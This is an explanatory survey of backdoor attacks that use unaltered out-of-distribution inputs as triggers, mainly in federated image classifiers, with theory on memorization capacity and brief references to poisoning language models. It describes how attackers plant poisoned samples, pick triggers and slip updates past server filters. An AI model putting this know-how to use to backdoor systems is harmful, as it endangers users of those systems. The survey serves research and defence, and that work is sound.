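# Out-of-distribution inputs as backdoor triggers in machine-learning models

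## Backdoors, triggers and unfamiliar inputs

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the model and that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. The trigger is whatever in the input activates the backdoor. In the best-known attacks, the trigger is a mark added to an image, such as a sticker on a road sign. In a newer variant, it is an ordinary, unaltered input of a kind that the model's task never includes, such as a picture of a tree given to a model that tells road signs apart. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, or OOD. To create this kind of backdoor, the attacker trains the model on examples of the same kind under a false label.

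### Classifiers and backdoors

Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability becomes the input's label. Training sets the model's parameters, the many adjustable numbers that determine its output. The developer gathers examples with correct labels, uses a loss function to measure how far the model's outputs are from those labels, and adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. The developer then tests the model on examples held back from training. A good score doesn't show how the model will behave on kinds of input that are missing from the test set.

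In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) exploited this gap to build what is now the standard example. They used a traffic-sign detector and 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed limits. Each copy is a poisoned sample, a training example that the attacker has inserted or relabelled. "Speed limit" is the target label, the output the attacker wants.

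After training, the detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. The figure was 94.2% when the trigger was a small picture of a bomb and 93.7% when it was a flower. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. The second standard measure is main-task accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. It averaged 90.0% for an honestly trained detector and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored ones. On their own, these averages would give an owner little reason for suspicion, although the bomb version's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was down from 88.3% to 76.3%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

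Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, give a general definition of a backdoored model as one that learns two tasks at once. The model gives the correct label for inputs without the trigger (the main task) and the label the attacker has assigned for inputs with it (the backdoor task). Both tasks use the same set of labels, so the attacker has to pick the target from classes that the model already has.

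A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input that someone alters at the time of use to fool an honestly trained model. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) explain in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that adversarial examples exploit the boundaries a model has already drawn between classes, while a backdoor attacker shifts those boundaries during training. A backdoor can therefore work on an input that no one has altered.

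### Federated learning

To plant poisoned samples, an attacker needs some way into the training process. Gu and colleagues had in mind a company that outsources its training or downloads a finished model. Research on OOD triggers mostly assumes a different route, federated learning, in which many participants train one model together without pooling their data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google with mobile phones in mind, because the photographs and typed messages on a phone are useful for training but too private to collect. The participants, called clients, may equally be hospitals or companies. Training proceeds in rounds:

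1. A central server chooses some or all of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains that model for a short while on its own data.
3. Each client sends back its update, the change in the parameters that this local training produced.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the current model, and starts the next round.

The averaging step is known as federated averaging. If *w*<sub>t</sub> stands for the model's parameters at the start of round *t*, Δ<sub>k</sub> for the update from client *k*, *n*<sub>k</sub> for the number of training examples that client holds, and *n* for the total across all clients in the round, then

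$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

A client with twice as much data counts twice as much. Many simulations drop the weights and take a plain average, partly because a dishonest client could exaggerate the size of its dataset.

Suppose 20 hospitals hold 1,000 images each, so each update has a weight of one twentieth, and an attacker controls 4 of them. The attacker share, the fraction of clients the attacker controls, is then 20%. One parameter is currently 0.50. The 16 honest hospitals' updates would move it to 0.51 on average, and the 4 malicious ones would move it to 0.60. The new value is 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.528, and all the hospitals start the next round from there. Whether the honest hospitals then pull it back depends on whether training on their own data lowers it. Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, and Xu, Zhang and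 Hu (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, both ran simulations with these proportions, though Neves treats an attacker share nearer 1% as realistic for most deployments.

The server has no access to the training examples, so it cannot check them for false labels. At best, it can examine the updates and discard those that look wrong. The share of malicious updates that get past such a filter is the malicious acceptance rate. Filtering is hard because honest updates also differ from one another. If one person photographs dogs and another photographs cars, their phones will send back quite different updates. Data that vary between clients in this way are called non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed", and McMahan and colleagues counted them among the defining features of the setting. Some systems use secure aggregation, a protocol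 that gives the server only the sum of the updates. This protects clients' privacy but prevents the server from checking individual clients.

### Three kinds of unmodified trigger

Neves distinguishes three cases in which the attacker leaves the input unmodified, based on how that input relates to the honest clients' data.

An in-distribution trigger belongs to a class that is common in the honest clients' data. In Neves's example, the attacker labels pictures of dogs as trucks. Honest clients have many correctly labelled pictures of dogs, so their updates work against the false label in every round. A successful attack is also hard to hide, because a ten-class model that labels every dog a truck misclassifies about a tenth of a balanced test set.

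An edge-case trigger is a rare but legitimate member of a known class, such as a Southwest Airlines aircraft labelled as a truck. "Aeroplane" is one of the model's classes, and a clean model would normally recognise the aircraft, but the honest clients have few or no pictures of aircraft in that livery, so their data does little to correct the error. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced this type of trigger. It defines a *p*-edge-case set as a set of examples in which each input occurs with probability at most *p* in the task's data, for some small *p* greater than zero.

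An out-of-distribution (OOD) trigger comes from a class that is absent from the honest clients' training data. Neves removed every picture of a camel from that data and let the attacker supply pictures of camels labelled as clouds. The choice of classes alludes to a crash in which a Tesla hit a camel on a highway. One hypothesis is that the car's software had never been trained on camels and mistook the animal for a cloud of sand. Neves asked whether an attacker could cause this kind of error deliberately.

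In Wang and colleagues' notation, OOD inputs are the case *p* = 0. They deliberately left this case out of their definition because earlier work had found such inputs easier to detect than rare members of a known class. An OOD detector is a test that scores how unfamiliar an input is, so that a system can reject it. Ease of detection affects how stealthy an OOD trigger can be, and Wang and colleagues raised it five years before Neves and Xu and colleagues took up the attack.

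In theory, a small probability is clearly distinct from zero, but nobody can compute the probability of a particular photograph. Experimenters therefore count an object as OOD if the task has no class for it. Whether an object is OOD then depends on the task, so a tree is OOD for a model that only sorts signs into types but not for one that identifies plants. It also depends on the model's design. The detector that Gu and colleagues attacked can output "not a traffic sign", which is the right answer for a tree, while a plain classifier must choose some sign.

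Xu and colleagues see an advantage for the attacker in triggers that have no correct label. A model that generalises well may still classify the oddly painted aircraft as an aircraft, which weakens an edge-case backdoor. It cannot classify the camel correctly, because none of its classes fits. This also makes the attack's success harder to measure, since a clean model will give the camel some label too. If a clean model's labels for such inputs were spread evenly across ten classes, it would give the attacker's target label one time in ten, and the rate could be much higher where the target class resembles the trigger. An attack success rate for an OOD trigger therefore means little without the clean model's rate for comparison.

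In the attack Xu and colleagues describe, the same kind of OOD input serves as both the poison and the trigger. With a sticker, the attacker needs altered images for training and later an altered sign on the street, where a road crew may notice the sticker and peel it off. With an OOD trigger, the attacker collects pictures of some unrelated object, gives them all the target label, and mixes them into the training data of the clients the attacker controls. Any new example of that object can later activate the backdoor, so the attacker never has to add anything to an object. Xu and colleagues suggest trees or house numbers beside the road as triggers for a sign recogniser.

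An attacker who uses an OOD trigger instead of a sticker gives up the ability to make the model misread stop signs, which are inputs the owner cares about. The OOD trigger changes only the model's response to things that are not signs. This causes harm if the system acts on the false reading, for instance if a car brakes for a tree that it has taken for a stop sign.

### How the unmodified trigger developed

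The idea that an unmodified input could trigger a backdoor is as old as the idea of using a sticker as the trigger. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied face recognition systems like those that might control office doors. They distinguished two kinds of "key", their word for what defines the trigger. A pattern key is something that can be added to any face, such as a particular pair of sunglasses. An instance key is a specific input, such as a photograph of the attacker's own face, which the attacker wants the system to identify as a colleague with access to more rooms.

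The instance key needed only five poisoned images, added to a dataset of around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Chen and colleagues made them by adding slight random noise to copies of one photograph, and labelled them with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the trained model gave the false name to the photograph and to 20 new noisy copies of it. Accuracy on ordinary faces was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a clean model. The test images were near-duplicates of the poisoned ones, so the result shows only that the model learned to recognise one picture through a little noise. An OOD backdoor has to generalise further, from the camel images in the attacker's training data to new ones.

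Two side results in the same work come closer to OOD triggers. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends, presumably not in the dataset, and any of the 50 photographs worked as an instance key. In another experiment, they blended a Hello Kitty cartoon faintly into the poisoned faces. When later shown the cartoon alone, the models always labeled it as the target person, although it contained no human face. However, the poisoned samples were still altered faces, so the cartoon alone served only as a trigger and not as a poisoned sample.

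Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues used features that occur naturally in many pictures, rather than single pictures, as triggers. In what they called a semantic backdoor, the model gives the attacker's output on unmodified inputs that share some meaningful property. Using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they trained models to label certain cars as birds. Three separate backdoors responded to green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a vertically striped wall. They simulated 100 clients, ten of them active in each round, and gave the images with the chosen feature only to the attacker. An attacker who controlled one client's whole update could push the success rate to almost 100% in a single round, but poisoning the training data alone failed to plant the backdoor in that time.

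After the attack stopped, the striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that honest training overwrote the green-car backdoor sooner because green cars were closer to the honest clients' data. If so, inputs even further from that data should make more durable triggers, which is a large part of the case for OOD triggers. The evidence at this point was slight, because CIFAR-10 contains only 30 green cars and 12 cars in front of striped walls, and each success rate came from rotated and cropped versions of three held-back photographs. The same paper describes, but does not test, a scenario close to an OOD attack, in which a car's sign-recognition model learns to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Every billboard carrying that advertisement then becomes a trigger, although nobody has tampered with it.

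*Blind Backdoors*, by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, classifies backdoors by whether they require a change to the input at inference, when the finished model is in use. Some do, so someone must edit the image file or place an object in the scene. Others use a semantic trigger, which already occurs in some unmodified inputs. In the paper's example, a model that classifies film reviews rates every review containing a certain name as positive. Inputs with a semantic trigger belong to the set of normal inputs *X*, whereas images with an added pixel pattern lie outside it. A semantic trigger also has to be rare, because the main task and the backdoor task assign different labels to the same inputs and the model cannot satisfy both.

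An OOD trigger needs no alteration, like a semantic trigger, but it lies outside *X*, like a patched image. The main task assigns no label to an OOD input such as a camel, so the backdoor task's label for it doesn't conflict with the main task, and the attacker can make the trigger as broad as they like.

Published lists of attack types have been slow to include out-of-distribution (OOD) triggers. *XMAM* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoors in federated learning, lists trigger-based, semantic and edge-case backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, sorts triggers into patches, blended patterns, semantic attributes and geometric transformations. Neither has an OOD category. Some researchers doubt that one is needed. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) group OOD patterns with artificial corner patches as unlikely to occur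 in practice, and argue that a realistic trigger should be natural and in-distribution, such as a pair of sunglasses on a face.

### Unfamiliar data as a carrier only

The phrase "out-of-distribution" also appears in work on a different problem, in which an attacker has a finished model but not its training data. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, attacked models that describe images in words. They took 3,000 public image-text pairs, unlike the model's own training data, and made 3,000 poisoned copies, each with a small pixel pattern added to the image and a fixed phrase inserted into the text. Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, had earlier used images from unrelated tasks or from the web in a similar way. Their attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on classification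 tasks and lowered main-task performance by about 2%. In both cases, the attacker uses the unfamiliar images only to put the backdoor into the model. Anyone who wants to activate it must still add the trigger pattern to an input, so these success rates are not evidence about triggers that work without altering the input.

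## The argument that unfamiliar inputs make stealthy triggers

Stealth is one of the main reasons researchers give for taking OOD triggers seriously. Xu and colleagues call their attack "more covert and practical" than earlier ones, and Neves considers the OOD trigger "probably the most stealthy" of the three kinds that leave the input unmodified.

Whether an attack is stealthy depends on who is looking and where they look. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) searched for traces of ten backdoor attacks in three places: the triggered image, the model's internal representation of it, and the model's parameters. No family of attacks left only small traces in all three. For example, two attacks that slightly warp an image or coarsen its colours barely changed what a viewer sees but could still leave evidence inside the model. None of the ten attacks used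 an OOD trigger, and the image measurements would not apply to one because they compare an altered image with its original, which an OOD trigger does not have.

The claim that OOD triggers are stealthy combines four separate claims, each about a different observer:

- A bystander sees nothing odd in the scene.
- Nobody inspects the poisoned samples.
- Ordinary accuracy tests do not include the trigger.
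- The server cannot tell malicious updates from honest ones.

### The bystander

Xu and colleagues argue that OOD objects occur naturally in the environment, so people have difficulty seeing them as anomalous. This is plausible for their examples, since a passer-by has no reason to remark on a tree or a house number. However, it is an assumption, because they measured how models and server-side filters respond and did not test human viewers. *Hide and Seek* (2022), which used more than 1,500 questionnaire responses to study whether people notice manipulated images, found that attack papers rarely test their claims of stealth.

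The advantage also looks smaller beside attacks that use everyday objects as triggers, since sunglasses attract no more attention than a tree does. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers wearing seven such objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and stickers. In one of their three face recognition models, six of the seven triggers succeeded at least 98% of the time, while earrings succeeded 69% of the time.

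In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched public photo collections for objects that could serve as triggers without anyone taking new pictures. The objects they found included jeans, chairs, wheels and chain-link fences. In one set of experiments, the backdoored models gave the target label to 68% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images fell from 79% to 72%.

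In both studies, the trigger changes how the model labels another object. A model might classify a cup of coffee correctly on its own but label it "human" when a potted plant stands next to it. To attack a particular cup, someone has to put the plant there. An OOD trigger works without a second object, and the roadside tree is already in place. But the attacker cannot choose where the trees are. If the backdoor has to activate at a particular junction that has no suitable object, the attacker must put one there, as with the plant.

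### Inspection of the training data

Xu and colleagues base this claim on the privacy of client data in federated learning. But that privacy hides every kind of poisoned sample equally, so it gives OOD inputs no particular advantage.

An OOD sample is a particularly bad choice for the attacker when people can look through the dataset. Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, make a similar point about physical objects. A human inspector can notice when a label contradicts the picture, especially if all the mislabelled pictures contain the same visible object. They showed that an attacker can plant a physical-object backdoor without false labels. An attacker whose poisoned samples are themselves OOD can't avoid false labels, because none of the model's labels is true of those samples. The mismatch is also more obvious. An inspector has to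 know the person to notice that a photograph of a face has the wrong name, but anyone can see that a handwritten digit is not a truck.

By a rough calculation, if someone pooled the clients' data, even a small random check would probably include at least one such sample. In Xu and colleagues' standard simulation, 20% of clients are malicious, and each replaces 30% of its data with OOD images. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the pooled images are poisoned. A random check of 50 images would then include at least one poisoned image with probability 1 − 0.94<sup>50</sup>, or about 95%.

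Wenger and colleagues argue that modern datasets are too large for defences that rely on people spotting wrong labels. This is a good objection to finding and removing every poisoned sample by hand, but a spot check needs to find only one to raise suspicion. Spot checks fail when the attacker needs very few samples. Chen and colleagues' attack on face recognition used five poisoned images among about 600,000, so a random check of 500 images would find one of them only about 0.4% of the time.

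### Accuracy tests

Neves calls OOD triggers stealthy because developers "do not even consider samples" from the missing class. A standard test set contains only the classes the model can output, so the backdoor need not lower the model's test score. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulations without any defence, main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.80% with the attack and 91.93% without it.

This is the best supported of the four claims, although ordinary tests miss stickers too. OOD triggers are harder to catch with accuracy tests than other unmodified inputs. A successful in-distribution backdoor lowers accuracy on a whole class, and a careful tester could collect edge-case examples and label them correctly. But a tester can't include camels in an accuracy test if the model has no label for them, because no answer would count as right.

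A tester can, however, look for suspicious patterns instead of right answers. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2021), Raj, Pal and Arora proposed collecting common accessories, such as wigs, hats and sunglasses, and searching that collection for the trigger. To look for OOD triggers, a tester could similarly show the model many kinds of unrelated pictures and check whether it gives one kind the same label almost every time. A clean model would also do this for some kinds, so the tester would need one for comparison. The pictures would probably include trees and handwritten digits, but an attacker who picked a more obscure object might escape detection.

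The camel collision, which inspired Neves's study, is weak evidence about any of this. Neves cites only a video of the crash, which cannot show how the software classified the animal. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists a better documented collision in its incident monitor. *Tesla FSD Fails to Detect Deer, Raises Safety Concerns* (2024) covers a Tesla that hit a deer while using the company's "Full Self-Driving" software and neither slowed down nor stopped afterwards. Neither case shows any sign of an attacker, but the deer collision suggests that a real attacker would benefit from investigators having an innocent explanation at hand.

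### The server

Xu and colleagues report that the basic version of their attack is not hidden from the server. Training on OOD images moves a malicious client's model away from honest clients' models, and two existing filters removed most of the malicious updates. Xu and colleagues had to modify the attack to get past such filters, then built a defence that detects the modified version by a different statistical trace.

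Neves expects natural-looking triggers to be harder for the server to detect because the poisoned samples share many features with honest clients' data, so the model needs only subtle changes to learn them. The disagreement comes partly from how much the term "OOD" covers. Neves used photographs of animals from the same collections as the rest of the data. A camel may belong to a missing class, but the model has been trained on other images with legs, fur and sky. Xu and colleagues mostly used handwritten digits, which have far less in common with colour photographs of vehicles and animals, so Neves's argument is weaker for digits.

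Secure aggregation would hide malicious updates, but it would do so whatever the poisoned samples contain.

### The dispute over distance from the data

Wang and colleagues object that OOD inputs are easier to detect, which could let a defender catch the trigger when someone uses it. Xu and colleagues object that a good model may still classify edge cases correctly, in which case the backdoor would not work. These objections concern separate properties, so an OOD backdoor could be both more reliable and easier to catch.

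Wang and colleagues' experiments give some support to Xu and colleagues. When honest clients held some of the edge-case examples with correct labels, the backdoor weakened in all five tasks, though it was still fairly strong when they held half of these examples. With a true OOD trigger, honest clients have no correct label to give, so they cannot correct the model this way. But in Neves's simulations on CIFAR-10, the edge-case backdoor lasted longer than the OOD one, so other factors must matter too.

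Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, give a formal measure of distance. They treat a task as a probability distribution over pairs of an input *x* and a label *y*. If *P* is the distribution for the main task and *Q* is the same distribution with poisoned samples mixed in, the backdoor distance is

$$d(P,Q) = \sup_{h}\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[h(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[h(x,y)]\big).$$

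Here *h* is any function that scores each pair between 0 and 1, and the distance is the largest gap in average score that any such function can achieve. A distance of 0 means the two tasks are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap. In experiments on four datasets with six detection methods, Tang and colleagues found that backdoors were easier to detect when the distance between the tasks was greater.

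The formula does not imply that OOD backdoors are easier to detect than edge-case ones. If 6% of *Q* consists of camels labelled "cloud", the best *h* scores these pairs 0 and all others 1, so the average is 1 under *P* and 0.94 under *Q*, and the distance is 0.06. The distance is the same if the 6% consists instead of Southwest Airlines aircraft labelled "truck". The main task may include a few such aircraft, but only with the label "aeroplane", so the same scoring works.

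A suitable *h* is easier to find for the camels than for the aircraft. For the camels, *h* can ignore the label and check only whether the picture shows something that belongs to the task, whereas for the aircraft it has to use both the picture and the label to detect that the label is wrong. This supports Wang and colleagues' view, since an OOD detector doesn't need the correct label. But it does need the trigger to look unfamiliar, and a model trained on the trigger may no longer treat it as unfamiliar.

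### Accidental activation

The more ordinary the trigger, the more often it will appear when the attacker does not want it to. Wenger and colleagues measured this problem in their face recognition experiments by having the volunteers wear 26 other common accessories. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. Such errors could make the model's owner suspicious, perhaps before the model is deployed.

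The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The other accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 new pairs of sunglasses activated it at all. This was because three people in the clean training data wore ordinary glasses. When Wenger and colleagues removed those people and trained new models, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. The original model had learned from the correctly labelled faces with glasses to distinguish the trigger from similar objects. A model may not learn this distinction for an OOD trigger, because similar objects are usually missing from the clean data too. A backdoor trained on one kind of tree might respond to bushes or lamp posts.

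Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 cars each drive 50 kilometres a day and pass 100 trees per kilometre, for 5 million sightings a day. The software mistakes one tree in 10,000 for a possible sign and passes it to the sign classifier, so the classifier receives 500 trees a day. If the backdoor labels 90% of them as stop signs, the fleet reports 450 false stop signs a day. A clean model that spread its predictions evenly over 40 types of sign would report 12 or 13. The manufacturer would probably notice the difference quickly.

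Now suppose the trigger is a camel, and the whole fleet passes only five a day. At the same rates, the backdoor would activate by accident about once in six years. But the attacker could not count on a camel being there when needed and would have to bring one, which bystanders would notice. Wenger and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which the object should be unusual enough to avoid accidental activation but common enough not to attract attention.

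Language models show the same effect. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoors triggered by a single word activated by accident on 0.8% to 1.2% of ordinary requests. With a two-word trigger, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%.

### When a false label does harm

A sign classifier shown an image of a tree gives a wrong answer with or without a backdoor, but a backdoor lets the attacker choose which one. Xu and colleagues consider a defence ideal if it makes the model's predictions on OOD inputs random.

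Whether this matters depends on the rest of the system. If an earlier stage rejects everything that is not a sign, the tree never reaches the classifier. If the tree gets through, misreading it as a stop sign might make the car brake in moving traffic, while misreading it as a "no parking" sign would probably have no effect.

The camel example is ambiguous. Neves suggests that the car would have avoided the collision if it had recognised an animal. If the software has a class for animals, the camel is an edge case, because it is a rare member of a known class. If the software has no such class, none of its labels would have been right, and the camel's safety would depend on whether the car brakes for any large object in its path, whatever the label.

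The harm is more direct when a system acts on the label alone, as a door lock with face recognition might. A stranger is not on the staff list and so has no correct label. Even a clean classifier would give the stranger some employee's name unless the system could reject unknown faces. A backdoor like Chen and colleagues' lets the attacker choose the employee, and therefore which doors open.

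## Theory: why a model can learn any label for inputs outside its data

Training a face recognition model on employees does not determine which employee's name it will give a stranger, so an attacker can choose that name without making the model worse at recognising employees. The same is true of much simpler models, and for the simplest ones a little arithmetic explains why.

### A two-dimensional example

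Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>). The clean training data are the point (1, 0), labeled +1, and the point (−1, 0), labeled −1. The classifier computes the score *x*<sub>1</sub> + *c* *x*<sub>2</sub> and returns its sign. Training can adjust only *c*.

Both clean points have *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0, so their scores are 1 and −1 for any value of *c*. The classifier is therefore right on all the clean data whether *c* is 5 or −5. The point (0, 3) lies off the line that holds the clean data, so it can represent an OOD input. Its score is 3*c*, so a positive *c* gives it the label +1 and a negative *c* gives it −1, without changing accuracy on the clean data.

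An attacker who wants the label −1 adds one poisoned sample, the point (0, 3) with that label. Any negative *c* now fits all three points. Inputs close to the poisoned sample get the target label too. For example, with *c* = −1, the point (0.2, 2.5) scores −2.3.

Honest training does not undo this. Each training step changes *c* by an amount proportional to *x*<sub>2</sub>, so the clean points never move it. In federated learning, the honest clients would return *c* unchanged. Suppose *c* starts at 1 and the attacker's clients always return −1. With an attacker share of 20%, the averaged *c* turns negative in round 4. With a share of 1%, it turns negative in round 69. A small share delays the backdoor but does not prevent it, because honest training never moves *c* back toward 1. A real network processes clean and unfamiliar inputs with many of the same parameters, so honest training does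 disturb a backdoor to some extent.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the example for linear models. The poisoned sample lies in an unused direction, meaning one where the clean inputs have zero mean and zero variance. A pixel that is black in every clean image is one example. The best model trained with the poisoned sample then gives the same output on every clean input as the best model trained without it.

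A single poisoned sample can also be enough when the clean data use every direction, but the proof may then require that sample to be very long. For a linear classifier, the proof requires a length greater than *nτR*, where *n* is the number of clean examples, *R* is the length of the longest one, and *τ* is an upper limit on how closely any of them aligns with the poisoned sample. With *n* = 50,000 and *τ* = 0.05, the sample would have to be more than 2,500 times as long as the longest clean input. Pixel values have a maximum, so no photograph could be that long. Peinemann and colleagues found that much shorter samples worked in their experiments, but they explicitly left aside whether a defender would notice them.

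### Memorization capacity

The classifier in the example is vulnerable because it has a parameter that the clean data do not determine. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define a numerical measure of how much freedom the clean data leave in any family of two-class classifiers.

Let *H* be the set of classifiers that the model can represent, *D* the distribution of clean inputs, and *h*\* the classifier that gives every input its true label. The model can memorize *k* irrelevant sets on top of *h*\* if there are *k* non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>k</sub> with the following property. For every way of assigning a label *b*<sub>i</sub> (+1 or −1) to each set, *H* contains a classifier *ĥ* such that

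$$\hat h(x)=b_i \ \text{ for all } x\in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1 .$$

The memorization capacity is the largest such *k*. In the two-dimensional example it is at least 1, because the single point (0, 3) can have either label. More generally, if a linear classifier takes *d* numbers as input and the clean data lie in a subspace of *s* dimensions, the capacity is at least *d* − *s*. For images of 1,000 pixels, 200 of which are always black, it is at least 200. An attacker could plant 200 backdoors at once and choose each one's label separately.

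A model can also have no spare capacity. Suppose the clean points fill a whole disc around (0, 0) and the true label is the sign of *x*<sub>1</sub>. Any nonzero value of *c* tilts the boundary between the classes and mislabels a wedge of clean points. The clean data therefore determine *c*, and with it the label of nearly every point outside the disc. An attacker needs spare capacity in the model as well as an unfamiliar input, because an input can be far from the training data and still have a label that the attacker cannot change without mislabeling clean points.

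Filling the whole space with clean data does not always remove the slack. Manoj and Blum give the example of functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that may change sign a limited number of times. If the true labels need two changes and the model allows ten, the model can use the other eight to flip the label at four isolated points, with two changes for each. A single point has probability zero, so the flips do not affect accuracy. Large neural networks have a great deal of this slack, since they can fit even training sets with random labels.

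#### From capacity to a backdoor

Manoj and Blum study patch triggers, which they define as changes to an input that don't change its true label. The attacker takes examples from outside the target class, patches them, and gives them the target label. The learner then picks a classifier with as few training errors as possible. In this setting, the attacker can succeed if and only if the memorization capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that a permitted patch can produce.

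A nonzero capacity is sufficient because some classifier in *H* then fits both the clean and the poisoned examples without error, so the learner will choose a classifier with no training errors. By a standard result in learning theory, if there are enough training examples of each kind, this classifier will also make few errors on new examples of each kind. A nonzero capacity is necessary because otherwise no classifier in *H* can label the patched inputs as the attacker wants and still agree with *h*\* on clean inputs.

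The number of poisoned samples that the proof requires is of the order

$$m \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\mathrm{VC}(H)+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big),$$

where *ε* is the share of triggered inputs that may escape the target label and *δ* is the probability that the attack fails. VC(*H*), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the model is: it is the largest number of points that classifiers in *H* can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with ten inputs has a VC dimension of 11. With *ε* = *δ* = 0.05, the formula gives about 280 samples, up to a constant factor.

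The formula does not include the size of the clean dataset. The same 280 samples would make up 2.7% of the training data if added to 10,000 clean examples and 0.003% if added to ten million. This fraction has no effect because the clean examples do not conflict with the poisoned ones, and the learner fits them all. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) likewise found that the absolute number of poisoned samples was the main factor in success when they fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

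#### What carries over to OOD triggers

The two theorems do not apply directly to OOD triggers because an OOD input has no true label. Manoj and Blum's patches preserve an input's true label, and their attack succeeds when the model assigns the patched input the opposite label.

The definition of memorization capacity does not depend on patches, however, so the set of all camel pictures can be one of the sets *X*<sub>i</sub>. If the model can give that whole set either label, the argument for sufficiency still works, provided that the camels in the poisoned samples are typical of those later used as triggers. The argument for necessity changes, because if the clean data force a single label on all camels, an attacker needs no backdoor to get that label and must accept errors on clean inputs to get the other.

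Manoj and Blum also show that a learner can detect poisoning or train a model that resists it, but only if the learner has a list of the possible patches. Nobody has a comparable list of all the objects that a task leaves out.

### Where clean data are scarce

Real data seldom leave a direction completely unused. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, work out what happens when clean data are merely rare near the poisoned samples. In their model, the attacker adds the same vector *η* to a fraction *ρ* of the training inputs and relabels them. If *η* is long enough compared with the separation of the classes in its direction, the error on triggered inputs satisfies

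$$r^{\text{bd}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,r^{\text{poi}} + \frac{C}{\rho^{\alpha}}\,h^{\alpha}.$$

Here *r*<sup>poi</sup> is the ordinary error of learning from the poisoned dataset, which usually shrinks as the dataset grows, and *C* and *α* are constants that depend on the loss function. Interference from clean data is measured by *h*, the probability that a clean input lies further than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average along the trigger's direction. The bound for clean inputs has the same form, with 1 − *ρ* in place of *ρ*.

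Suppose the trigger has length 8 and the clean data follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation in the trigger's direction is 1, *h* is the probability of falling more than two standard deviations from the average, or about 4.6%. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the same distance is four standard deviations and *h* is about 0.006%. For a trigger of a given length, the attacker therefore does best in the direction where the clean data vary least. In a direction where the clean data do not vary at all, a trigger of any length works, as in the two-dimensional example.

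A small simulation was consistent with this. It used 100 training points, 20 of them poisoned on average, in two classes centred on (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger was perpendicular to the line joining the two class centres, the direction in which the clean data varied least.

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, express the same idea as a ratio of densities, in a form that covers OOD inputs more naturally. Let *p*(*x*) be the density of clean data at the input *x*, and *q*(*x*) the density of poisoned samples. If *μ*<sub>clean</sub>(*x*) is the probability of the target label under clean data, a perfect learner trained on the mixture would give the target label the probability

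$$\mu_{\text{poison}}(x)=\frac{(1-\rho)\,p(x)\,\mu_{\text{clean}}(x)+\rho\,q(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x)+\rho\,q(x)} .$$

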